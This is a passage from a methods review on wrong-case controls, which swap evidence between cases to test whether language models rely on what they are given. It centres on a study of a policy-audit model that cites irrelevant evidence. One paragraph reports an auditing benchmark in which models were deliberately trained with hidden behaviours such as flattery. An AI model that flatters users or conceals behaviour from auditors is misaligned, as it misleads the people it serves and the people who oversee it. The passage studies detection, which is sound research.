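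They warn that passages can support an inference without containing the answer word for word. Their own "partial" condition used extracts that came from relevant documents but did not contain the answer. When the prompt tentatively suggested the earlier wrong answer, models given on-topic but irrelevant passages repeated it in 58.6% of the answers they committed to, compared with 29.5% for models given the partial evidence. Some of that drop may come from changes in which questions the models chose to answer, but the extracts probably contained useful information that a search for the answer would have missed.

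Researchers should therefore first search the donor evidence automatically for the answer, including alternative spellings, number formats and dates, and then have a person read a sample of donors. This search is almost useless for yes-or-no questions, since roughly half the donors may support the right answer by chance.

A file name or an earlier turn in the conversation may also leak facts from the original evidence. If the system can search, it may find the original document again. *CellChain* guards against a different leak by fixing its measurement histories before any model runs and taking them from 36 compounds that do not appear in the questions.

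The matched evidence also needs checking, because a swap can only remove information that the evidence contained. Pagadala and colleagues excluded 177 combinations of model and question because they could not assemble suitable passages containing the answer. Without such a check, an evaluator might conclude that a model ignored its evidence when in fact the search program had failed to supply any relevant evidence.

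### Matching length and format

Apart from its content, the donor's evidence should match the original in every respect that might affect the model, including total length and number of items. A prompt with 20 numbered passages offers more to cite than one with four, so a difference in number alone could change the citation rate.

*Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* carefully matches its placebo headings to the real ones by depth. The study attached to each passage the path of headings above it, such as an article's title followed by a section and a subsection. For the placebo, the researchers permuted these paths only among those of equal depth, so a three-level path always replaced another three-level path. They aimed to give every passage a path from a different document, and their procedure counts any passage that ended up with one from its own document.

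They then scored how well a search program ranked the right passages, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Wikipedia articles | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct headings (M) | 0.413 | 0.125 |
| Headings from other documents (W) | 0.403 | 0.109 |
| No headings (N) | 0.403 | 0.117 |
| Correspondence effect (M − W) | +0.010 | +0.016 |
| Presence effect (W − N) | 0.000 | −0.008 |
| Total effect (M − N) | +0.010 | +0.008 |

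For the scientific papers, comparing correct headings with no headings would have shown only half of the correspondence effect, because the harm from adding text offset part of the benefit of correct headings. These effects are small, and the study measured only the search program's ranking, not the answers of a model that reads the passages.

Pagadala and colleagues matched the word counts of their passages to within 10%. An evaluator can often do this without cutting or padding anything, by grouping cases by amount of evidence and choosing donors within each group. The groups should not be too small, or each case will have only one or two possible donors.

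Names are harder to handle because a substitute lease names another tenant and another flat, and a model that checks for such mismatches may abstain. Leaving the names in tests whether the system detects that it has the wrong file, while changing them to match the case tests whether the answer follows the content of a file that appears to belong there. Both are reasonable experiments, but a model that does well on the first may do badly on the second. Item numbers raise the same issue if they contain a case number.

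### Keeping the instructions identical

In *MagTrace*, Sun and Peng (2026) report that differences in instructions spoiled their comparison. They built an agent that searches the scientific literature for a material's magnetic order, the pattern in which its magnetic moments line up. To measure how much searching helped, they compared the agent with the same language model answering from memory, and with that model reading the abstracts from a single search. The three conditions were supposed to differ only in the evidence and in what the model was told about it.

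During development they broke this rule twice, and each time it changed a conclusion without causing any visible error:

- The agent had to report the temperature at which each magnetic order applied, but the two simpler conditions did not. The scoring program skipped the temperature check when that field was empty, so leaving it out could only help.
- The simpler conditions lacked the definition of a matching answer and the instructions for assigning confidence. The comparison therefore partly measured which version of the model knew the scoring rules.

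Sun and Peng now build all their prompts from one file, and an automatic test confirms that the shared parts are identical character for character. This is easier in a wrong-case control than in their comparison, because every condition that supplies evidence can use the same template. Sun and Peng allow differences in what they tell the model about its evidence, but in a wrong-case control even the heading above the evidence should stay the same.

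The heading above the earlier messages a model is given may have a large effect on whether it brings them up. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between ten people and an AI companion. They gave a model ten earlier messages and asked it to reply to a new one. When the new message needed nothing from the past, 60.8% of replies still brought up the past if the heading was "retrieved memories", compared with 50.8% if the same messages were headed "earlier messages from this chat". When the new message did need the past, the figures were 62.6% and 48.5%. Behnam and colleagues attribute the difference to the heading, but they also changed the order of the messages from best match first to oldest first, so the heading may not explain all of it.

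### Whether to tell the model about the swap

Evaluators usually don't tell the model that the evidence may belong to another case. Such a warning changes the instructions and encourages the model to abstain. An evaluator who wants to know whether warnings help should include the same warning in the matched condition. The result then shows how a model behaves when it has reason to be suspicious, which may be more relevant for a system whose search program often returns the wrong file.

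A model may do badly with a file from the wrong case partly because it has rarely seen such a mismatch. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* addresses this by training a second model with mismatched headers. That model is familiar with wrong headers but has had no chance to learn a consistent link between header and program, so its results help to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from reliance on the header. Few evaluators can retrain a commercial model. A no-evidence condition and more than one kind of donor are weaker substitutes, but they at least show whether the model does badly with any mismatched text.

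### Replacing all or part of the evidence

Replacing all the evidence shows whether the answer depends on the supplied material as a whole, while replacing one item, as Mahadi and colleagues did with the governing section of an act, shows whether it depends on that item given the rest. When only one item is replaced, a small drop in performance is ambiguous, because the remaining items may contain enough to reach the answer. Partial replacement also makes the mismatch harder to notice, which may be useful for testing a system whose searches usually return both good and bad passages.

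If the system can run its own searches, the evaluator has to decide whether to allow them. In a small experiment with 25 or 26 questions per model, Pagadala and colleagues put either a passage that settled the question or an irrelevant one in the prompt, then let the model search. The decisive passage raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. Even with that passage, Nemotron used up its searches without answering in 19 of 51 runs. With searching on, the comparison therefore measures how much it helps to have the passage before searching, and it includes failures that have little to do with reading. An evaluator who wants to know only whether the model uses what it was given should turn searching off.

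### Re-pairing saved outputs

A similar procedure takes less compute because it doesn't run the model again. The evaluator compares the model's saved answers with another case's evidence or reference answers. This shows how easily an output passes the check by chance, but not whether the model would have answered differently given the other case's evidence, since the model never receives it.

Behnam and colleagues used this approach to examine methods for finding earlier messages in a conversation. Each method ranked the earlier messages and succeeded if its top five included a message the reply needed. The researchers then replaced the list of needed messages and scored the same rankings again. The "recency" method returns the latest messages, and the "word matching" method looks for words shared with the new message.

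| Messages counted as needed | Held fixed | Destroyed | Recency | Word matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real ones | | | 0.979 | 0.282 |
| Messages at distances borrowed from another case | The available messages and the distribution of distances | The link with what the new message is about | 0.982 | 0.216 |
| Messages at random positions | The available messages and the number needed | The distances and the link with the content | 0.104 | 0.056 |
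| Messages known to be wrong | Nothing | Everything | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Recency scores just as well when the needed messages are unrelated to the conversation, so its 0.979 reflects only that needed messages are usually recent. About three quarters of the word-matching score also remains, which suggests that word matching also tends to pick messages at typical distances, although Behnam and colleagues emphasize the drop. The last row checks the scoring program, which would be faulty if any method scored above zero there.

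For citations, an evaluator can pair each saved statement with a passage from a different case and run the usual support checker. If the checker approves 15% of these mismatched pairs, an 80% support rate on the real pairs is weaker evidence that the passages support the statements. This test requires no further runs of the model being tested, and it seems worth doing before a full wrong-case control, because a checker that approves mismatched pairs will make the later results hard to interpret.

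A table like the one above also helps in planning a wrong-case control. Listing what the swap holds fixed and what it changes makes it easier to notice, for instance, that the donors are all longer than the originals.

### Counting independent cases

Several answers about the same document are not independent cases, and the interval around an effect has to allow for that.

The placebo heading study dealt with this by resampling whole papers. It had 4,303 questions about 1,508 scientific papers. The researchers drew 1,508 papers at random with replacement, took all the questions about each one, and recalculated the average difference between conditions. They did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling questions instead would have treated the sample as nearly three times larger than it was.

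The same principle applies to repeated runs. Sun and Peng ran each of 18 materials six times in each condition, which gave 108 answers per condition, but they calculated their interval by resampling the 18 materials. Their model scored 0.128 higher with a single search than from memory, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.255. More runs per material would narrow that interval only a little. Chu and colleagues collected 240 final answers in each condition of each repetition, but based their intervals on the 12 repetitions. In a study of when a model should abstain, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 2,331 answers to 500 mathematics problems, and their bounds on the error rate widened when they counted each problem once.

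A wrong-case control should use several donors for each case, because one unlucky assignment can distort the result. If case i is correct with matched evidence, let Mᵢ = 1, and otherwise let Mᵢ = 0. If wᵢₖ records the same thing for its kth donor, out of K donors, then:

- Wᵢ = (wᵢ₁ + … + wᵢₖ + … + wᵢK) / K
- Correspondence effect = the average of Mᵢ − Wᵢ over all cases

The evaluator averages over donors first and then resamples patients or documents.

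With a large number of reassignments, an evaluator can also ask how unusual the real assignment is. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, compared a real result with 79 results from permuted data. If B is the number of permutations and b is the number that do at least as well as the real assignment, then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

With 79 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/80, or 0.0125. With five it is 1/6, so five donor assignments can average out some of the effect of an unlucky assignment but can never give a significant result by this method.

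### Fixing the analysis beforehand

Evaluators should choose the cases, the scoring rule and the main comparison before they see the results. The placebo heading study fixed four comparisons on one measure in advance and treated everything else as exploratory. Sun and Peng disclose that they set several scoring rules after reading the answers. They checked that their conditions rank in the same order without those rules. Otherwise, a reader might reasonably have worried that the rules affected the ranking.

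Deciding which cases to count in the denominator needs the same care. In Pagadala and colleagues' main experiment, eight of 26,665 prompts were too long for the model, and they counted these as failures. Eight is too few to matter, but wrong-case prompts may fail more often than matched ones, and removing the failures would then make the wrong-case condition look better than it was. Calculating accuracy only on the cases the model answered is also risky, because the swap changes how often a model abstains and the two conditions would then cover different cases.

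### How small an effect the test could find

A result of "no difference" means little unless the test could have found one. For paired cases, a rough formula for the smallest correspondence effect that a study would detect four times out of five, at the usual 0.05 threshold, is

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(d / n),

where n is the number of independent cases and d is the share of cases whose outcome changes between the two conditions. In the invented example of 100 cases, 18 changed, so the smallest detectable effect is about 2.8 × √(0.18 / 100) = 0.12, or 12 points. To detect an effect of 5 points with the same d, the evaluator would need about 565 cases. Many wrong-case studies of citation could therefore miss effects large enough to matter to a user.

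The formula assumes that the rest of the procedure works, and Liang and colleagues show that it may not. They studied whether the internal signals of image-recognition models help small classifiers predict when those models are wrong. In one experiment, they generated the outcomes so that these signals could not help. Comparisons with two kinds of shuffled signals still showed a benefit in 308 and 293 of 1,920 tests, mainly because the software selected classifiers by one measure while the comparison scored them by another. Using the same measure for both reduced the false findings to 27 and 26.

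They then planted a small genuine effect and ran 20 trials in each of two settings. Their corrected comparison with the unaugmented classifier detected the effect in none of the trials, while a test based on the 79 permutations detected it in 11 trials in one setting and 10 in the other. This work did not involve documents or citations, and its error rates won't carry over, but the two checks are easy to copy. Running the matched condition twice, as Fasolino did, checks for false findings. To check for missed effects, an evaluator can add invented cases, such as leases with made-up notice periods that no model could have learned in training. If the system answers these correctly with matched evidence and the control still shows no correspondence effect, something is wrong with the control.

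### A protocol

1. Choose the cases, the scoring rule and one main comparison, and write them down. Confirm that each case's own evidence contains what the answer needs.
2. Sort the cases into groups with similar numbers of items and similar length. Within each group, put the patients or documents in random order, keep each one's cases together, and choose at least three shifts that are long enough to leave every case with a different patient or document.
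3. Search every donor for the correct answer and read a sample by hand. Replace unsuitable donors before running the model, and record how many there were.
4. Build all the prompts that contain evidence from one template. Compare them automatically to confirm that only the evidence differs, and switch off searching unless it is part of the question.
5. Run the matched condition twice, the wrong-case condition once per donor, and the no-evidence condition once. Add a set of same-topic donors if the budget allows.
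6. Save the answer, the citations and any abstention from every run, and count failed runs as not correct.
7. Average over donors within each case, then resample whole patients or documents to get an interval.
8. Publish the interval together with the smallest effect the study could have detected, the donor assignments and a few complete prompts.

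## What happened when evidence packages were swapped between policy audits?

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, ran a wrong-case control on a language model that audits AI regulations. The model received a passage from a law or policy with a package of numbered evidence about it, and had to report the passage's main issues, citing evidence for each finding. In the control, the package belonged to a different passage, and the prompt did not mention this. The model cited the wrong package almost as often as the right one, and reviewers still rated most of the reports as largely correct.

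Unlike in the lease example, the passage itself stayed in the prompt, and only the evidence about it came from elsewhere. The equivalent would be keeping the tenant's own lease but attaching notes about somebody else's.

### What the auditor received

The 60 passages come from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and governance documents. They were drawn from 11 documents, including the EU AI Act and China's rules on recommendation algorithms. The auditor was Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It wrote one report per passage under each of ten conditions, 600 in total.

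Most evidence-citing models receive documents, but most of Yoo's packages described the internal activity of a second model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, as it read the passage. Researchers call this white-box evidence, and the packages contained four kinds of it. Some researchers want outside auditors to have access to the internals of AI systems, and Yoo wanted to know whether an auditor could make good use of this evidence.

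The most readable entries were sparse-autoencoder labels. Gemma represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers that people can't interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few "features" from many thousands. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes a feature as a detector that lights up when the model recognizes a specific concept. Yoo used the autoencoders that Google DeepMind (2024) released for Gemma 2. Each entry gave the feature's label, its layer in the network and the words that activated it most. An invented example would be "transparency duties, layer 12, most active on 'shall disclose'". Software usually writes such labels from texts that activate the feature, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) points out that they can be vague or inaccurate. Yoo used labels that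 people had revised, where these existed.

Logit-lens entries are harder to read. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and it normally converts its numbers into predicted words only after the last one. The logit lens performs this conversion early, which shows what the model would predict if it had to stop at that layer. If h is the list of numbers at some layer, the score for every word in the vocabulary is

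W · LN(h),

where LN rescales the list and W is the matrix that the model uses for its final predictions. Yoo recorded the five highest-scoring words or word pieces at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that such words show what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model will write or what it uses internally.

The third kind recorded whether Gemma's top prediction changed when Yoo pushed its internal state toward the idea of a binding obligation. The fourth consisted of short explanations in plain English, which added little independent information because Yoo generated them from the autoencoder labels.

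Even when the evidence matches the passage, it shows only how Gemma reacted to the law, while the auditor's findings are about what the law requires. So Yoo's prompt made the passage "the primary source of truth" and described the evidence entries as hypotheses or pointers. The auditor was supposed to cite an entry only if it directly supported a finding.

Reviewers scored four of the ten conditions on all 60 passages:

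- The surface package contained up to five sentences from the passage itself, which a program selected by counting words such as "risk" and "compliance".
- The matched internal package contained all four kinds of white-box evidence for the right passage, with 19.7 entries on average.
- The hybrid package combined these two and had 23.0 entries on average.
- The wrong-case internal package was the matched internal package for another passage.

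The other six conditions were the passage with no package, each of the four kinds of internal evidence alone, and unrevised autoencoder labels.

### The auditor cited the wrong package just as heavily

The auditor made 10.13 citations per report with the matched internal package, 9.65 with the wrong-case package, and 3.87 with the surface package. The number of citations therefore depended on how much there was to cite, and hardly at all on whether the evidence belonged to the passage.

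The auditor cited 93.2% of the available autoencoder entries in the matched condition and 95.9% in the wrong-case condition. Yoo counted 68 citations of autoencoder entries with matched packages, so the 60 packages contained only about 73 such entries, little more than one each. The two percentages correspond to 68 and 70 out of 73. They are good evidence that the auditor cited these entries almost automatically, but the increase of two citations under the swap is too small to be meaningful.

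In the matched condition, the auditor cited 33.9% of the logit-lens entries, 3.1% of the steering entries and 2.8% of the plain-English explanations. Yoo interprets this as the auditor favouring entries with readable labels. That is plausible, although the explanations were also readable and the auditor almost never cited them. Position may also have mattered, if the autoencoder entries came first in the package, as they do in Yoo's descriptions.

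All of these citations passed the check for citation validity. Let Z be the set of identifiers that a report cites and E the package that the auditor received. Yoo's check gives

V = 1 if every identifier in Z belongs to an entry in E, and V = 0 otherwise.

This formula doesn't include the passage, so it can't detect evidence that concerns a different passage. If someone replaces E with another passage's package, the auditor cites from the new E, and V is still 1. Yoo also ran the check after a cleanup step that fixed inconsistent citations, so a perfect score partly reflects the cleanup.

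A slightly better check would have taken little effort. Each autoencoder entry included the words that had activated the feature, and in a swapped package those words came from another passage. A program could have searched for them in the passage under audit and flagged entries whose words were missing. It would have missed entries with common phrases such as "shall ensure" but caught those with longer quotations. The auditor could have made the same comparison, since the prompt contained both texts.

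### How reviewers scored the reports

Before seeing any reports, reviewers wrote a brief for each passage listing its issues, actors and obligations. They then scored each report from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Correctness measures how well the report matches the brief. Grounding measures whether the report's main claims are tied to specific text in the passage. Usefulness measures whether the report would help an auditor notice the issue. Misuse measures whether the report reads too much into internal evidence, cites too much of it or relies on irrelevant entries, so a lower score is better.

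| Package | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Matched internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Wrong-case internal | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |
| Matched minus wrong-case | +0.97 | +0.58 | +1.37 | −2.50 |

Even before any swap, the matched internal package did worse than the surface package, which was a few sentences copied from the passage. It lowered grounding in 53 of 60 cases and never raised it. The hybrid package did best on usefulness, beating the surface package in 17 cases, tying in 40 and losing in 3.

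Under the swap, 39 of the 60 reports scored at least 4 on both correctness and misuse. Yoo considers these the most dangerous reports, because a reader who checks only whether the conclusions sound right would approve them. The reports have a field for cautionary notes, but it contained a warning about weak evidence in only 3 of the 39.

### The confidentiality case

One of the passages contains Articles 29 and 30 of the Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms. Article 29 requires people who inspect recommendation services to keep confidential the personal information and trade secrets they learn. Article 30 allows any organization or individual to report violations and requires the responsible departments to handle those reports promptly. A good report should therefore cover both confidentiality and complaints.

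| Package | What the report did | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Found both issues, with some gaps in grounding | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Matched internal | Narrowed to confidentiality and legal liability | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Hybrid | Covered both issues, mostly citing the surface entries | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong-case internal | Made a partly correct finding on confidentiality, citing evidence about transparency | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

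With the wrong package, the auditor could still find the confidentiality duty by reading Article 29. It then cited autoencoder, logit-lens and steering entries about transparency in a different passage. Transparency is a common theme in AI regulation, so the citations would look natural to someone skimming the report. But they are irrelevant to Article 29, and arguably misleading, because the article is about keeping information secret.

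The correctness scores in this case are a little odd. The report with matched evidence got full marks, although Yoo describes it as narrowed to confidentiality and liability and the brief also listed the right to complain. The report with wrong-case evidence lost a point for being only partly correct. These descriptions make it hard to tell how much the two reports differed in substance.

### Did the wrong package affect the findings?

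The 39 reports show that correct findings can come with irrelevant citations, but they don't show where the auditor got each finding. A correct report in the wrong-case condition doesn't mean that the auditor ignored the package or answered from parametric memory, because the auditor also had the passage, which contained everything it needed.

Average correctness nevertheless fell by almost a full point when only the package changed. Yoo tests each condition against the surface package and does not give a paired comparison of matched and wrong-case packages, but the score counts settle the direction:

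| Correctness score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched internal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 36 |
| Wrong-case internal | 0 | 1 | 20 | 39 | 0 |

Every matched report scored at least 4 and every wrong-case report scored at most 4, so the wrong-case report never scored higher than the matched one for the same passage. The two could tie only when both scored 4, which happened at most 24 times, so the wrong-case report scored lower in at least 36 cases. Random variation between runs would not produce 36 changes in one direction and none in the other. The passages come from only 11 documents and are not fully independent, but that is unlikely to explain a result this lopsided.

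The most natural explanation is that the irrelevant evidence distracted the auditor. A second case that Yoo describes fits this explanation. A passage from the EU AI Act exempts some systems from the "high risk" category but always classifies systems that profile people as high risk. With the wrong-case package, the auditor reported a gap in risk assessment and missed part of the rule on profiling.

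The irrelevant citations may also have influenced the reviewers. Yoo describes the briefs as blind but does not describe hiding the condition or the citations from the people who scored the reports. A reviewer who sees ten irrelevant citations may well mark down the whole report. The scores are regular enough to make this a real concern. All 60 matched reports scored exactly 4 on usefulness. In the wrong-case condition, 1 report scored 2 on correctness, 20 scored 3 and 39 scored 4; on usefulness, 1 scored 1, 20 scored 2 and 39 scored 3. In both worked cases, the wrong-case report scored one point lower on usefulness than on correctness. This looks more like a standard deduction than two separate judgments. I suspect the package did affect the auditor, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

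The study also can't show whether the swap lowered correctness because the auditor lost useful evidence or because the wrong evidence misled it, since reviewers did not score the reports that the auditor wrote from the passage alone. If those reports would have averaged 4.6, the matched package added nothing to correctness and the wrong one lowered it by a point, whereas an average of 3.6 would mean that the matched package raised it by a point and the wrong one had no effect. The first seems more likely, because the auditor scored 4.68 with the surface package, which only repeats sentences from the passage. But having the key sentences picked out may have helped the auditor, so the surface condition can't replace a no-evidence condition.

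### How much depends on the reviewers

All 60 wrong-case reports scored 5 on misuse, so requiring a high misuse score excluded none of them, and 39 is the number of wrong-case reports with a correctness score of 4. The uniform misuse score is not very informative, because every internal entry in that condition was irrelevant by design and any report that relied on one should have scored high. Similarly, the surface package contained no internal evidence to misuse, and all 60 of its reports scored 1.

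The count of 39 depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers scored correctness. If they had scored every report one point lower, no wrong-case report would have reached 4, and the count would have been 0. If they had scored every report one point higher, the count would have been 59.

That matters because reviewers often differed by a point. Yoo compared two reviewers on 20 of the passages, with these results:

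| Question | Same score | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 48% | 91% | 0.25 |
| Grounding | 48% | 91% | 0.50 |
| Usefulness | 53% | 93% | 0.46 |
| Misuse | 56% | 98% | 0.88 |

Weighted kappa compares the reviewers' disagreement with what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two reviewers) / (average squared difference if their scores were paired at random).

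A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On misuse, about 42% of the pairs differed by one point and 2% by more, which gives an average squared difference of about 0.5. Misuse scores run from 1 to 5, and random pairing would give an average squared difference of about 4.5 if the scores were spread as in the full set of 60 passages. This gives κ ≈ 1 − 0.5/4.5 = 0.89, very close to the published value. The reviewers agreed on which reports belonged at the top and bottom of the scale, and those reports came mostly from the wrong-case and surface conditions. The high κ doesn't show that the reviewers could distinguish reports within a condition.

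Most correctness scores were 4 or 5. Pairing the scores for the 60 passages at random would give an average squared difference of only about 0.9. Kappa is low because one-point differences between reviewers are enough to produce most of that amount. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* calls a version of this problem the "kappa paradox", in which raters agree often but kappa is small because chance agreement is also high. A kappa of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that the reviewers scored almost at random, but it does make their correctness scores a poor basis for ranking similar reports or counting how many pass a threshold. The drop of nearly one point between conditions is more reliable than the count of 39.

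### How good was the matched evidence?

Yoo's matched evidence may have had little relevance to lose in a swap. On the same 20 passages, reviewers also scored reports that used only one kind of internal evidence, taken from the right passage. Reports that used only logit-lens entries averaged 2.40 on correctness and 1.25 on grounding. Reports that used the wrong-case package, which mixed all four kinds, scored 3.63 and 2.67 on the full set of 60. The comparison is rough because the sets differ, but the kind of evidence may have mattered more than whether it came from the right passage.

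In a separate experiment, Yoo looked for places in Gemma that affect its answers to simple legal questions. The questions came in pairs of prompts, with the second prompt altered to favour the wrong answer. Yoo copied Gemma's internal state at one layer and one position from the first prompt into the second, and measured how much of the preference for the correct answer returned. If m is the difference in log probability between the correct and the wrong answer, then

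recovery = (m after copying − m altered) / (m original − m altered).

For questions about whether a rule is binding, copying the state at the last position of the prompt recovered 20% of the preference at layer 7 and 14% at layer 8, both above the 9% threshold Yoo derived from random locations. For questions about who has authority, no location passed. The first result disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt, and the main analysis used only six pairs of each type. Yoo therefore found little evidence that Gemma has stable internal states for legal concepts, while the auditor freely cited broad labels such as "transparency" and "accountability".

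Yoo did not measure the quality of the autoencoder labels and acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate a bad way of presenting evidence from bad evidence. Other research on such labels is mixed. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability and the trained ones 0.90. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, found a larger gap in a model that reads clinical-trial protocols. A second language model could use the label to pick out the right passages for 46% of the trained features and 20% of the random ones.

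### Donors from the same law

Yoo assigned donors by a shift along the list of cases, and the description includes no rule against donors from the same law. With 60 passages from 11 documents, the number of same-law swaps could depend heavily on the order of the list. If the list were sorted by document and the shift were one place, only the last passage of each document would get a package from a different law, and the other 49 would get one from their own. In a random order, perhaps five passages would get a package from their own law if the documents contributed equally, and more would if a few documents dominated.

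In the confidentiality case, the swapped-in evidence was about transparency, and another passage in the study covers transparency duties in the same Chinese rules. Yoo doesn't say which audit the evidence came from, so the overlap may be a coincidence.

Like other similar donors, packages from the same law could make the drop in correctness either too small or too large. They also make a misuse score of 5 harder to justify, because a feature labelled "transparency", for example, could be active in both passages. The swapped label would then be true of the passage under audit.

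### One small auditor

The auditor is a small model, far less capable than the best models of late 2026, and Yoo notes that the pattern may be specific to it. No study has repeated this design with a stronger auditor, but two have given newer models similar evidence.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to find hidden behaviours, such as flattery, that they had trained into 56 other models. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. Access to sparse autoencoders or the logit lens helped it little. The researchers suggest that such agents underuse their tools, fail to separate signal from noise, or don't turn what they find into good hypotheses. That task had no passage to read, so Yoo's poor results with these tools do not come only from a weak auditor or from giving it evidence it didn't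 need.

Shen used autoencoder labels to help language models predict whether clinical trials would be completed. Each line of evidence gave a label and the outcome it had accompanied in past trials. Shen then reversed every line, so that signs of early termination became signs of completion. DeepSeek-v4-flash did 8.1 points worse with the reversed evidence than with none (95% interval from 1.9 to 14.2 points worse). GPT-5.6-terra scored 62.9 unaided and 63.7 after revising its answers with the reversed evidence. In the full procedure, which adds a step for choosing between drafts, it scored 59.8. The interval for that change from the unaided score runs from 9.3 points worse to 3.2 points better.

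The stronger model may therefore be less affected by misleading internal evidence, though the intervals are wide. Reversed evidence also differs from wrong-case evidence because its labels still describe the right trial. A model that keeps its findings correct might still cite the irrelevant entries, which was the more striking failure in Yoo's study.

### Proposed follow-up conditions

Yoo proposes several further conditions, each aimed at a different explanation of the results:

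| Condition | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A hybrid package with a limit on its size | Whether the hybrid package does well because it includes sentences from the passage, or because it is larger and more varied |
| Surface evidence combined with wrong-case internal evidence | Whether sentences from the passage protect the auditor from irrelevant entries |
| Internal evidence with the labels hidden or only the numbers shown | Whether readable labels cause the auditor to trust the evidence too much |
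| Internal evidence that the auditor can see but not cite | Whether the evidence changes the findings even without citations |
| A different auditor model or a stricter prompt | Whether the pattern is specific to Qwen |

The fourth condition seems the most valuable for judging citations. If correctness falls just as much when the auditor can read the wrong-case evidence but can't cite it, then reading the evidence is enough to change the findings, and the citations are a poor record of its influence. This condition would also remove the irrelevant citations that might have biased the reviewers.

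Yoo has published all 600 reports, so some of the remaining questions can be answered without producing new ones. Reviewers could score the 60 passage-only reports, which would show whether the wrong package made reports worse or merely failed to improve them. They could rescore the matched and wrong-case reports with the citations removed and the order randomized. If the published packages identify their donors, someone could compare the passages that received a package from their own law with those that did not.

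## Do answers stay correct when the evidence belongs to another case?

In Yoo's policy audit, reviewers still rated most reports as largely correct after the swap, but the auditor could still read the law itself. When a swap removes everything the answer depends on, results vary far more. One model abstained every time, even on questions it could answer from memory. Other systems still gave verdicts, most of them correct. In a biology benchmark, most of the strong models followed the wrong evidence so consistently that they scored well below chance.

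### Abstaining on questions the model can answer

Under its standard instruction, Fasolino's compressed Llama 3.1 8B had to answer only from the supplied passages or abstain. Each condition had 147 runs:

| Condition | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Passages retrieved for the question | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passages, told to answer from its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| Three true passages on other topics | 0% | 100% |

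Lack of knowledge could explain at most about one in six of the abstentions in the last row. Distraction is also a poor explanation, because a distracted model would have given at least a few wrong answers. The model seems to have abstained because it was following the instruction.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the retrieved passages. The model could answer eight questions from memory but not with retrieval, and the search had failed for these questions. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered the San Francisco 49ers without passages and "Not enough information" with them.

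The 147 runs come from only 37 distinct questions. If each question counts once, 37 abstentions out of 37 are compatible with a true abstention rate of about 92% on similar questions. The scoring program also checks for phrases such as "not provided" before it checks for the answer, so a reply that said the information was missing and then named the team anyway would count as an abstention.

Fasolino did not test the off-topic passages while allowing the model to answer from memory, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Correct answers to most questions would then have confirmed that the instruction was responsible.

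Models do not usually follow an instruction to abstain every time. In Cuconasu and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B abstained only about 30% of the time under a similar instruction. The newer models tested by Pagadala and colleagues varied widely in how often they abstained when passages were on topic but lacked the answer. Fasolino's off-topic passages were easier to recognize as useless than those on-topic ones.

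### Unchanged answers that are really abstentions

If abstaining counts as an answer, a model that is being careful can appear to ignore its evidence. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports a swap with this problem. Chen and Li asked Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or did not contain enough information. For the controls, they took 64 claims from each of three collections and exchanged evidence between claims. FEVER uses sentences from Wikipedia, FEVEROUS adds tables, and SciFact pairs each scientific claim with three abstracts.

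After the swap, they reported agreement rather than accuracy. Agreement is the share of cases in which the model gave the same answer as in the unaltered control, whether or not that answer was correct.

| Collection | Model | Agreement after swapping evidence | Agreement after reordering the same evidence | Agreement after reassigning the answer letters | Accuracy with no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
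| FEVER | Qwen | 53.9% | 82.1% | 84.8% | 39.1% |
| FEVER | Llama | 53.5% | 80.7% | 52.7% | 24.2% |
| FEVEROUS | Qwen | 36.5% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 1.6% |
| FEVEROUS | Llama | 24.4% | 79.6% | 69.8% | 1.6% |
| SciFact | Qwen | 78.5% | 93.8% | 93.3% | 83.9% |
| SciFact | Llama | 80.3% | 91.4% | 69.2% | 79.2% |

On SciFact, about 80% of answers stayed correct after the swap, and the models were about as accurate with no evidence. In that condition, Qwen answered "not enough information" every time, and Llama did the same or gave an invalid reply in all but one case, so their accuracy does not show that they already knew the science. Qwen's 83.9% accuracy without evidence is the share of SciFact pairs for which "not enough information" is the right answer. Most of the abstracts did not settle the claim they came with, so the swap often replaced one irrelevant abstract with another.

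On FEVEROUS, "not enough information" was the right answer for only one claim in 64, and agreement after the swap was much lower. The difference between the collections probably has more to do with how often the models abstained before the swap than with how much they knew. Splitting the agreement figures by the original answer would show whether this is right.

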